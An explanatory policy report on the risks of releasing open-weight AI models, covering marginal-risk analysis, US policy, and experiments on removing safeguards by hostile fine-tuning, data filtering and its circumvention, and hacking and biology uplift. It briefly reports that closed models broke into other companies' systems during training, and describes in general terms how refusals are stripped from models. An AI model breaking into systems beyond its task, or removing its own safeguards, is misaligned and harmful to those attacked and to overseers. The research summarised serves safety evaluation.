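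Kapoor and colleagues' other main argument is that the evidence of harm is weak. They examined seven studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found that six lacked the evidence to show that open models add to the risk. They stress that this doesn't make the studies wrong. The seventh, on computer-generated images of child sexual abuse, addressed every part of their test. In their own analysis, they also found considerable added risk from fine-tuned image generators that produce sexual images of real people without their consent.

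Their co-authors include staff of Meta, Hugging Face, GitHub and Mozilla AI, which all benefit from open models or open software, but most work at universities or non-profit organisations. They disagree with the survey's rule mainly because they place the burden of proof differently. They think policymakers should consider further measures once research shows that the added risk is significant, whereas under the survey's rule the same six gaps would count against publishing a powerful model.

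### The marginal-risk test

Kapoor and colleagues applied a six-step test to those studies to estimate marginal risk, which is the risk that open weights add to what people can already do with closed models and other tools. In one of their examples, a 2023 study, Julian Hazell found that language models could write convincing "spear phishing" emails (scams tailored to the recipient) at negligible cost. The last column of the table applies the same steps to an imaginary open-weight model that can carry out long cyberattacks by itself, as the best closed models of 2026 can.

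| Step | Phishing emails | A 2026 model that can hack |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What is the threat? | Unskilled criminals have a model write tailored scams | Unskilled criminals have an AI agent break into a company |
| 2. How large is the risk without open models? | The study gives examples but no overall measure of harm | Gangs and states already attack, some with AI |
| 3. What defences exist? | Email filters and protections in operating systems | Software updates, layered security, and account bans by developers of closed models |
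| 4. What shows that open models add risk? | Nothing on whether they help scams past those defences | Closed models have the skill, and an open copy would lack monitoring |
| 5. How easily can defenders adapt? | AI can help detect scams, but the study doesn't test how well | AI can find flaws, but every user has to install the fix |
| 6. What does the answer assume? | That filters will fail and that writing emails was a real obstacle | That defenders get good tools early and use them |

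The test doesn't show that open models are harmless for phishing. It's reasonable to worry that cheap, convincing emails could let a criminal target many more people. But an email also has to get past a filter, and the victim's computer may block whatever it links to. A researcher could supply much of the missing evidence by sending volunteers harmless emails written by people, closed models and open models, and comparing how many of each get through.

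Kapoor and colleagues also assessed, as an example, the use of open models to find software flaws, and rated the marginal risk as low. In early 2024 they knew of no attackers who had succeeded at this with open models. They doubted that developers of closed models could reliably spot misuse, because a request to find flaws in code may come from the code's owner.

The 2026 model changes several of these answers. In step 1, the threat is now that the model carries out an entire attack, so the criminal needs much less skill. The evidence in step 4 is also stronger. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged that their models had broken into other companies' systems during training. Step 3 matters more because an agent that works for hours leaves a longer trail than a single question. This gives the developer of a closed model a better chance to stop the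 attack.

Step 6 may matter most. Kapoor and colleagues based their low rating on the assumptions that defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools and that better models wouldn't dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence. A company that publishes its best hacking model on the first day gives it to attackers and defenders alike, which undermines the first assumption.

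The case for withholding a model's weights is weaker if an equally capable open-weight model is already available, since one more would add little risk. But small increases in risk compound when many developers publish in turn. If ten releases each raise the total risk by 5%, each looks minor, but together they raise it by 63%. Developers should therefore also compare a new model with what was available a few years earlier.

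Even a complete test doesn't settle whether to publish a model's weights. Kapoor and colleagues point out that such a test doesn't cover the benefits of a release or dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

### Do defenders gain as much as attackers?

With ordinary software, openness usually favours defenders. Attackers would probably find many of the flaws anyway, while openness lets more people help fix them and automatic updates deliver the fixes. Seger and colleagues, drawing on work by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, tentatively conclude that openness favours attackers more with highly capable AI models than with ordinary software. Developers often don't know why a model misbehaves, their fixes are rarely complete, and they can't make everyone install them.

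That argument is about repairing the AI model itself, but when a model finds flaws in other people's software, those flaws may be easy to fix. Defenders have some natural advantages, such as access to their own source code and network logs. They may also need open weights for some of the work, as Hugging Face did when closed models refused to help it investigate a break-in.

Who gets the model first may decide who benefits. Suppose attackers and defenders find the same software flaw on the day the weights are published. Attackers need two days to exploit it, and a hospital needs 60 days to install the fix, so the hospital is exposed for 58 days. If the software's maker had received the model 60 days earlier, the hospital could have been safe from the start. A short delay with early access for defenders could remove much of the danger without keeping the weights private forever, although it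 wouldn't help organisations that never install updates.

Defenders are worse off in biology, since nobody can distribute a vaccine as quickly as a software update. Kapoor and colleagues note that much of the dangerous information is already on the internet, and they cite two studies from early 2024 in which language models gave no significant advantage over internet access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that "sufficiently capable" models could help people turn public information into biological weapons, according to HuffPost's *Huang's Return To Nvidia Brings Open-Weight AI Debate To Forefront In Washington*. Anthropic earns its money from closed models, but his argument has merit, because a capable model could answer a novice's questions and correct his mistakes, which a library can't do.

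### From monitoring to support in US policy

In October 2023, President Biden ordered a study of open-weight models. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, received 332 public comments and published its findings in July 2024 as *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The agency concluded that there was too little evidence to show either that restrictions on open weights were warranted or that they would never be appropriate.

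NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* compares three options: restricting open weights, monitoring them and preparing to act, or accepting and promoting them. The agency chose the second. It wanted the government to collect evidence, in part through audits and research, and to measure how long open models take to catch up with closed ones. The government would then compare the evidence with agreed warning signs and restrict access or take other measures if necessary.

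NTIA (2024) explained in a fact sheet that its advice not to restrict open weights covered only "currently available systems", so it doesn't cover the models of 2026. NTIA also acknowledged that, under its approach, evidence of a serious danger might appear only after someone had developed or published the dangerous model. Monitoring closed models reduces this problem if open models lag behind them, because the government can see which capabilities are coming.

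President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. His administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, encouraged open-weight models and left developers to decide whether to publish them. In June 2026, Trump signed an order that lets the government examine certain models in the 30 days before their release. A testing framework followed in August. Xinhua, citing people familiar with the framework, reported that companies are to volunteer only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, also reported that open models would be exempt.

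The exemption does little harm while American open-weight models remain well behind the best closed ones. But it is based on how a company releases a model rather than on what the model can do. Testing before release is more valuable for an open model, because nobody can withdraw it afterwards. Xinhua's sources said open-weight models might face review later if their abilities improved sharply, but a later review would come too late for weights already published.

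In November 2026, a White House official described the administration's policy as "strong support" for open-weight models. Officials are less enthusiastic about Chinese ones. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports that they have considered requiring American companies to disclose publicly when they use Chinese models, but have not restricted those models.

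### Who decides what is safe enough?

Developers know their models best, but they also have money at stake. The Hindustan Times editorial points out that open Llama models hurt Meta's closed rivals without threatening its advertising business, while the safety measures Anthropic prefers favour companies that already own a lot of computing power. Governments have interests too, such as helping their own companies compete with China's.

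Seger and colleagues would let governments enforce safety measures through licences, fines or liability when the stakes are high enough. Kapoor and colleagues warn against making developers responsible for everything other people do with a published model, because developers can't monitor how it is used. Both positions are compatible with a rule about what a developer must check before it publishes a model.

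AI companies want an exemption from competition law so that they can work together against security threats. The Manhattan Institute proposes granting it on the condition that they publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, each after passing an independent risk evaluation. This would give outsiders a predictable supply of models and give companies a reason to accept testing. The plan would work much less well if fixed release dates put pressure on the evaluators to approve models.

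These decisions are probably best made separately. A legislature or regulator, answerable to the public, should set the acceptable level of risk. Independent evaluators should test whether a model's risk stays below that level with the safeguards removed. The developer can then decide whether to publish a model that passes. Only the few models that might add a severe risk would need this process, so a university could publish a small language model without asking anyone.

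Even a fair national process would give no say to most of the people it affects. If a US regulator allowed a dangerous release, people in India could be attacked using the model, and if it blocked a useful one, Indian companies and universities would lose a model they could have run themselves.

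## What do experiments show about the dangers of open-weight models?

Since 2025, several teams have tested how dangerous open-weight models become after someone removes their safeguards, and others have tried to build models that are harder to misuse.

### How long safeguards last

By 2023, researchers had shown that fine-tuning a model on a few harmful examples could stop it from refusing harmful requests. Even fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes weakened the refusals. Other researchers then developed "tamper-resistant" training, which aims to make safeguards survive later changes to the weights. They often reported that their methods withstood thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning (a step is one round of adjustments to the weights). But the best of these methods held for only several hundred steps when outside teams attacked them, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global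 AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal et al., 2026) compared 21 open-weight models under nine kinds of tampering, two of which used only harmless data. The researchers scored each model from 0 to 1 for how fully, specifically and convincingly it answered harmful requests. For each model and type of tampering, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that lost no more than a tenth of the model's score on a general knowledge and reasoning exam. Without this limit, some results would have looked more dangerous than they were. When the researchers maximised harmful answers alone, one model's exam score fell from 59% to 18%, and a model that damaged would be of little use to a criminal.

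All 21 models reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering. Five of them had extra protection, but only one of the five had a clearly lower highest score than its unprotected original. That model used Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), and the difference was 0.12. TAR also made the model much less capable. Before any tampering, it scored about 18% on the exam, compared with 45% for the original. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes TAR as promising but early-stage, and these results support calling it early-stage.

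Some defences did better against weak attacks. When Hossain and colleagues allowed at most 64 training steps and made only 2% of the data harmful, one defence cut a model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Such a defence might help a business that fine-tunes a model on data containing a little harmful material, but it wouldn't stop someone who is trying to remove the safeguards.

These scores measure whether a model's answers are convincing, not whether its advice would work. Most of the models were also small, with at most eight billion weights, though in preliminary tests models with 32 and 70 billion weights were about as easy to tamper with. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) compared the dangerous capabilities of Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 models before and after removing their safeguards, and found that the difference grew with model size. Testing models with their safeguards in place therefore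 understates the danger most for the largest models.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an expert could make the larger one. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the tests. The researchers imagined an attacker who had strong technical skills and could spend millions of dollars on computing power, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch.

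OpenAI first trained the model to comply with harmful requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without making it less capable. It then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to improve one version at biology and another at hacking. OpenAI didn't publish the weights of either version.

| Compared with | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3, a closed model | One point ahead on one of OpenAI's four tests, behind on the other three | Level or behind on every test |
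| DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3, open-weight models | Generally the best, though often by very little | Not compared |

SecureBio, a non-profit, ran four more biology tests. On average, the retrained gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than a version of DeepSeek R1 that could search the web.

The hacking training achieved little. The original model already answered every hacking question, so there were no refusals to remove, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as managing time badly or giving up too early. In simulated company networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed an attack without hints.

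OpenAI had already judged that o3 fell short of "High" capability in both fields. In biology, High means that a model could give novices meaningful help to make known biological threats. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's internal safety advisers reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss didn't reach High either, even after the hostile training. OpenAI then published the model.

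### What the comparison can justify

The retrained gpt-oss did worse than o3 on nearly every test, and OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its High threshold. This is good evidence that gpt-oss was below the threshold too, provided the tests measured the right skills and OpenAI judged o3 correctly. But gpt-oss can't have been far below it, since in July OpenAI had treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology as a precaution.

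The comparison with o3 doesn't show that publishing gpt-oss was as safe as selling monitored access to o3. In biology the researchers also used a version of o3 without refusals, which customers couldn't get.

Comparing gpt-oss with other open-weight models helps show how much risk its release added. Wallace and colleagues didn't give the other models the same hostile training, which would probably have raised their scores and narrowed gpt-oss's lead. The comparison therefore probably overstates the added risk slightly, which strengthens OpenAI's conclusion that the release added little in biology. For hacking, the researchers compared gpt-oss only with o3, so they didn't measure how much risk it added beyond that of other open-weight models.

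A small difference between gpt-oss and rival models doesn't show that gpt-oss is harmless, because the rivals might be dangerous too. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could reach High or even Critical capability without any one of them standing out, and they recommend judging a model's absolute risk as well as how it compares with rivals.

They also list reasons why they may have underestimated what an attacker could do. Their training data was fairly limited, their tools were simple, and they didn't try to restore the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Some of these weaknesses will matter more with time, because the tests used OpenAI's best methods from 2025 and people will still be able to get the weights in 2028, when newer methods will be available.

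OpenAI seems to have tested gpt-oss much more thoroughly than its competitors tested their models, although it had a commercial interest in the result and its own staff ran most of the tests. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), gpt-oss is the only frontier open-weight model known to have had hostile fine-tuning tests before release. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends treating such tests as a necessary step before any open-weight release.

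### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

If people can easily train a model to stop refusing, a developer could try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model in the first place. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They trained one on ordinary data and the others on data without most of the biology texts that might help someone make a weapon.

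The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. A more precise filter used a small AI model to identify which of these documents were really about the unwanted subjects. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

The researchers measured dangerous knowledge with multiple-choice questions about related but fairly harmless facts. The filtered models scored much lower than the unfiltered one, and no better than chance on a harder version without visible answer choices. Filtering did not noticeably reduce their general knowledge.

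O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. The models substantially resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't give the models this knowledge, but it quickly undid an alternative safeguard that the researchers had added after training.

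Even 10,000 steps takes little computing power. Each attack took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost $136 at an assumed price of $4 per chip per hour. O'Brien and colleagues think good training material could be a bigger obstacle than computing power, because the questions and texts they used had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to produce. Someone who wanted truly dangerous material would also need experts to write or select it. But a state weapons programme may already employ such experts, so this obstacle mainly holds back amateurs.

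Filtering also can't stop a model from using information that a user supplies. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models did well on biology questions. A filtered model that can search the web could therefore find and use much of the information removed from its training data. As O'Brien and colleagues point out, a person with the same search tool could read the passage without the model's help, but a novice may need it explained, which models are good at doing.

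Adding circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts the way a model processes harmful material, made the models worse at using passages containing such material. None of the defences held when the researchers both fine-tuned a model and gave it the harmful information.

The experiment leaves open how well filtering would work on a frontier model. Its models were small, had no chatbot training, and weren't meant to compete with the best models of their size. Filtering also has to be fairly complete. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss, it roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets, but Wallace and colleagues found that this had no substantial effect on the model's biology scores.

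Removing whole documents from training data wastes useful material, because unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless texts. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) therefore examines filtering individual tokens. It also mentions a finding that early language models sometimes learned things that didn't seem to be in their training data, which makes complete removal look harder.

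*Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that filtering training data seems to work better against complex abilities, such as helping to develop weapons, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text. A developer can leave out texts on dangerous biological viruses and still have a useful model. Hacking is particularly hard to filter out because it relies on the same coding skills that many customers pay for.

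### A challenge to the filtering result

In October 2026, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues questioned whether filtering makes a model harder to retrain at all. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, they took two of the original models from *Deep Ignorance* and made a mathematical change to some of the weights. The change needed little compute and left the models' answers the same, but it affected how quickly the models learned. The team then fine-tuned the original and altered versions for 293 steps and tested them on the training questions and on new ones.

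| Model | Correct on training questions | Correct on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, original | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered, original | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, altered to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, altered to learn slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

The altered filtered model learned the training questions as well as the original unfiltered one. An unfiltered model could also look resistant. When altered to learn more slowly, it did slightly worse on new questions than the original filtered model, even though it had been trained on the biology texts. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may give little or no protection against retraining once an attacker knows how to alter the filtered model.

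That conclusion seems too strong for the evidence. A model can answer its training questions correctly by memorising them, so the new questions are a better test of knowledge. On those, the altered filtered model still scored six points below the original unfiltered one, although this gap could be due to chance because each model had only three runs. The runs were also far shorter than the 10,000 steps in the earlier study. Rosati and colleagues themselves limit their finding to these runs and this amount of training.

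The theoretical argument is more general. In a simple constructed example, a model that contains no information about a task still learns it in one step. A developer therefore can't prove that a model will be slow to learn something dangerous just by showing that the model doesn't know it yet. Developers need to test filtered models against attackers who adapt to the defence, as they do with other safeguards.

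Filtering still limits what people can learn from a downloaded model if they don't retrain it. It is a reasonable extra precaution for a model that a developer would publish anyway, but a weak reason to publish one that would otherwise be too dangerous.

### What people have done with open-weight models

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove a model's safeguards, and that the main concern is highly motivated people. But one person can remove them and share the result for everyone else to download. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original models with their safeguards removed on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026. Other users had repackaged these in compressed form 8,164 times, and three accounts or groups made 52% of these copies.

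10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used such models, and classified 25% of them, or about 410, as explicitly malicious. This is evidence that the developers of those applications intended harm, but it doesn't show how many people used them, whether they worked, or whether a closed model would have worked equally well. Many people want uncensored models for legitimate reasons.

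The clearest evidence of actual harm concerns images. Bengio and colleagues reported in November 2025 that modified open-weight image generators had become the most common tools for producing AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

This harm is already serious, but it is weak evidence about whether open-weight models help people make weapons. An image generator can produce illegal images by itself, while someone who wants to make a biological weapon still has to do difficult laboratory work, so researchers need to test whether a model helps with that work.

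### Novices in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI models help novices with laboratory biology. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76). Participants could work in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They tried five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but with a harmless virus.

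The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance.

People with AI did somewhat better on several parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of them succeeded, against 55.3% of those without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps Hong and colleagues tracked. When the researchers combined the results from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean AI hindered people, to 2.62 times. The researchers did this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the main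 comparison.

The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle cells.

Hong and colleagues registered their main measure in advance, and the people assessing the samples didn't know who had used AI. One of the two funders represented on the advisory board was the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include the companies that made the models. The funders commented on the design but had no authority over it.

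### Why the trial doesn't settle the question

The trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues planned it assuming that about 19% of people would complete the core tasks without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people in either group succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success. The result is good evidence against a very large effect for these people and these models, but it can't rule out a moderate one.

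The trial also used models from mid-2025, such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with GPT-5 added in August. A newer model might give the correct DNA sequence or notice a mistake in a photograph. Hong and colleagues mention that specialised biology systems released since the trial make far fewer errors in such work. One wrong ingredient ruins an experiment, so help that is nearly good enough can produce the same result as no help. Fixing a few of a model's errors could therefore raise the success rate a lot, even if its test scores rose only slightly.

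People may also get better at using AI. The participants had four hours of training with the models, and 40% of the group with AI never uploaded an image. But participants who used the models more didn't do better at growing cells, so practice alone might not help much.

The trial's tasks were easier than a real attacker's work in some ways, because the organisers provided the laboratory and materials, and participants didn't have to combine the separate tasks into one project. But real attackers could also have advantages over the participants, such as more than eight weeks, colleagues, or previous training. The trial didn't measure how much AI helps a trained biologist.

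Participants in the trial also used closed models rather than open-weight ones. The models' safety classifiers (the filters that block dangerous requests) were switched off, so participants got roughly the help they could expect from an equally capable open-weight model without safeguards. The result therefore gives some reassurance about open-weight models that are as capable as the best closed models of mid-2025. For a more capable model, a developer would need a new trial, ideally with a version that testers had already fine-tuned for biology and with enough participants to detect a moderate effect.

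## Does one developer's restraint help if others publish?

Withholding a model that its developer considers too dangerous to publish does little to stop criminals if another company publishes an equally dangerous one a month later, because they can use that one instead.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best models overall between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It compared models using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. For each day in that period, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and identified the most recent date on which no model was significantly better.

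This method is lenient toward open-weight models. Epoch recalculated the index many times with resampled test results, and counted an open-weight model as level with an older model if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch required a higher central score, the gap grew to six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, published in April 2026, scored 151.6, between OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5).

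Epoch suspects the true gap is larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more for the public ones. Closed developers also withhold some of their best models, so Epoch can't score them.

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the gap in hacking skills between open-weight and frontier models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Each model had five attempts at 70 short tasks, which ranged in difficulty from work for a technically minded beginner to work for an expert with ten years' experience. The models also attempted long attacks on simulated company networks. Attacking the main network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

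| Test | Open-weight model | Gap to closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's general index, January to May 2026 | Best available each day | 4 months (6 on the stricter count) |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI's main simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| AISI's main simulated network | DeepSeek V4-Pro | More than 7 months |
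| Epoch's hacking index, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

AISI summarises its results as a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. That range slightly understates how far behind V4-Pro is, because V4-Pro got less far in the simulated network than a closed model released seven months earlier, which was not the best model at hacking at the time. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks, and the networks had no active defenders.

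AISI also warns that its result doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that made unusually large advances in April 2026. The last row of the table, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, might mean the gap has widened since then, but Epoch and AISI used different tests. According to The Decoder, a joint British and American evaluation found that Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 was well behind the leading US models at exploiting software flaws, though ahead of GLM-5.2. Kimi K3's safeguards did not block this work.

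Measuring the gap in months also leaves out price. A long run in AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro is weaker at hacking, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the same money.

### Who publishes

Chinese companies now publish most of the strongest open-weight models. These companies include Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and the phone maker Xiaomi. The French company Mistral also publishes weights.

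Several companies publish the weights of some models and withhold those of others. OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, but two days later it released GPT-5 without its weights. GPT-5 scores nine points higher on Epoch's index. Google publishes its small Gemma models and keeps Gemini closed. Meta became known for its open-weight Llama models, but in April 2026 it offered Muse Spark only through its own service. Even Alibaba, which has published many Qwen models, offers some of its larger ones only through an API.

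Z.ai was more cautious than usual with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. KrASIA reported that the company delayed the public release by about two weeks for security checks and limited the most sensitive hacking functions to selected partners and verified users. Z.ai had reason to worry, since GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding known software flaws, ahead of the Anthropic and OpenAI models in the comparison, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The delay was short, but it suggests that Chinese developers won't necessarily publish everything as soon as they can.

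### What four months are worth

If an equally capable open-weight model will appear in four months anyway, withholding a model gives defenders about four months to prepare. With access to the closed model, software makers can search their own code for flaws and send out fixes, hospitals and utilities can install them, and security companies can learn to recognise the model's style of attack. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives vetted organisations early use of its hacking models for this purpose, without handing over the weights.

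How much this helps depends on how quickly defenders fix flaws. As a hypothetical example, suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and defenders fix a constant share of the remaining flaws each month.

| Share fixed each month | Flaws left after 4 months | Flaws left after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 656 | 478 |
| 25% | 316 | 133 |
| 50% | 63 | 8 |

A security fix protects users only once they have installed it. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, after the fixes were public but before users received them. A software maker that publishes fixes well before delivering them could therefore waste part of the time gained through another company's restraint.

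A four-month delay helps much less against biological weapons. In a post on Anthropic's website, Dario Amodei estimates that defending against an engineered pandemic virus would take several years even in the best case. If it took three years, four months would cover a ninth of that time. The delay would still postpone the danger, and the benefit repeats with each generation of models. As long as the leading developers don't open-source their newest models, most attackers have to use tools about four months older than those available to defenders.

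Withholding a model has no benefit if an equally dangerous one can already be downloaded, or if a thief posts the withheld model online. It also has almost no benefit if nobody uses the extra months to prepare and the attacks just start later.

### Leaders and followers

"Others will publish anyway" is a good argument for a company whose model is no better than the open-weight ones people already have. It is much weaker for a company at the frontier, because any one of the leading companies could close the four-month gap in a day by publishing its best model.

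The benefit of one leader's restraint therefore depends on the others:

**Expected months gained = length of the gap × chance that no other leader publishes an equal model**

Suppose a company has four equally advanced competitors, each with an independent 20% chance of publishing, and withholding gains four months if none of them publishes. The chance that none does is 0.8⁴, or 41%, so withholding gains an average of 1.6 months. If each competitor had only a 2% chance of publishing, the average gain would be 3.7 months. A credible promise to withhold therefore makes other companies' restraint more valuable.

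Withholding weights also sets a leading developer back less than pausing its research would. The company can keep improving its model and selling access to it, so competitors don't necessarily gain time to overtake it. The people who would have used the weights lose the most.

### How a leader can shorten its own lead

The gap isn't a fixed feature of the industry. It depends partly on how much the followers can take from the leaders.

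If a leader published its best model, a follower could build its own next model on it and skip much of the expensive early training. US companies already do this with Chinese models. Reuters reported that the makers of Cursor, a programming tool, built their Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi. A follower with the weights could also distil the model without opening accounts that the leader might ban. The leader would keep some of its advantage because it would still have more chips and its unpublished methods, but its next model might be less than four months ahead.

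Theft could have the same effect for a single competitor. If that competitor normally publishes its models, everyone else could soon benefit as well.

Even if a leading developer keeps its weights secure, selling access lets competitors train their own models on its model's outputs, which is called distillation. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios of the White House accused Moonshot of using distillation to train Kimi K3. Amodei thinks distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the US frontier, but not past it. If he is right, the measured gap of four months partly depends on how well closed developers detect copying, and better detection would make withholding weights more useful.

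### The July 2026 letter

Kimi K3 alarmed Silicon Valley because it came close to the performance of the best US models. On 20 July 2026, Axios reported that the Trump administration was again considering ways to limit American use of Chinese models. On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, signed an open letter to Washington. Microsoft published it as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). OpenAI and Google joined that weekend, and by 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories.

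The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because nobody can recall released weights or easily trace modified versions, but they oppose "premature restrictions". Their main safety argument is that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that a few closed providers would become single points of failure. They also want the government to treat distillation as a normal technique and pursue only its unlawful uses.

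Anthropic was the only frontier developer that refused to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Amodei replied on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a "public good". He agreed with much of the letter but doubted that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, particularly in biology. He wants the government to take three other steps:

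- keep powerful chips and chip-making equipment out of China
- act against industrial-scale distillation
- require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release

Amodei and the letter's signatories disagree less than their public quarrel suggests. Both oppose a blanket ban and want targeted action against unlawful copying. They differ mainly over who should bear the burden of proof. The signatories ask for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants developers to test a capable model before anyone can be harmed. His proposal is closer to what most experts endorsed in GovAI's 2023 survey.

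### Who would profit

Each side's position fits its business fairly well. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model, so it gains when more people can run their own. Many other signatories host open-weight models or build products on them. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* reports that none of the first 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, though Meta, with Muse Spark, is arguably an exception.

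OpenAI and Google sell closed models, so their support is more surprising. But the letter makes requests of policymakers and doesn't commit its signers to publishing a model. Signing it required little of them and spared them the criticism that Anthropic received.

Anthropic would benefit from a ban on its cheaper Chinese competitors, so Amodei's opposition to one goes against the company's immediate interest. The measures he supports would still hurt those competitors. Chip controls would slow their training, and action against distillation would protect Anthropic's product. Compulsory tests would also be easier for a rich company to afford, although he would exempt less capable models made by startups and universities.

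### What Washington has done

The administration has so far preferred selective measures to a general ban. In 2025 the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI developers on its Entity List, which would have required US companies to get a licence to use their technology. By July 2026 officials were considering security warnings and limits on government purchases, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). That month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese developers found to have stolen intellectual property through distillation.

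According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), the Entity List action had not happened by mid-October. In November, officials were discussing the disclosure plan, which would require a company such as Airbnb to state on its website that its customer service agent uses Alibaba's Qwen. The Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China have opened an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese AI, and have written to Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor.

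### What a ban or an export control can reach

The government can act quickly against a model that stays on its developer's servers. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreign person use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The models stayed offline for nearly three weeks.

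The same order would have had almost no effect on a model people had already downloaded. The order also showed foreign customers how easily they could lose access to a closed American model, which gives them a good reason to prefer one they can download and keep.

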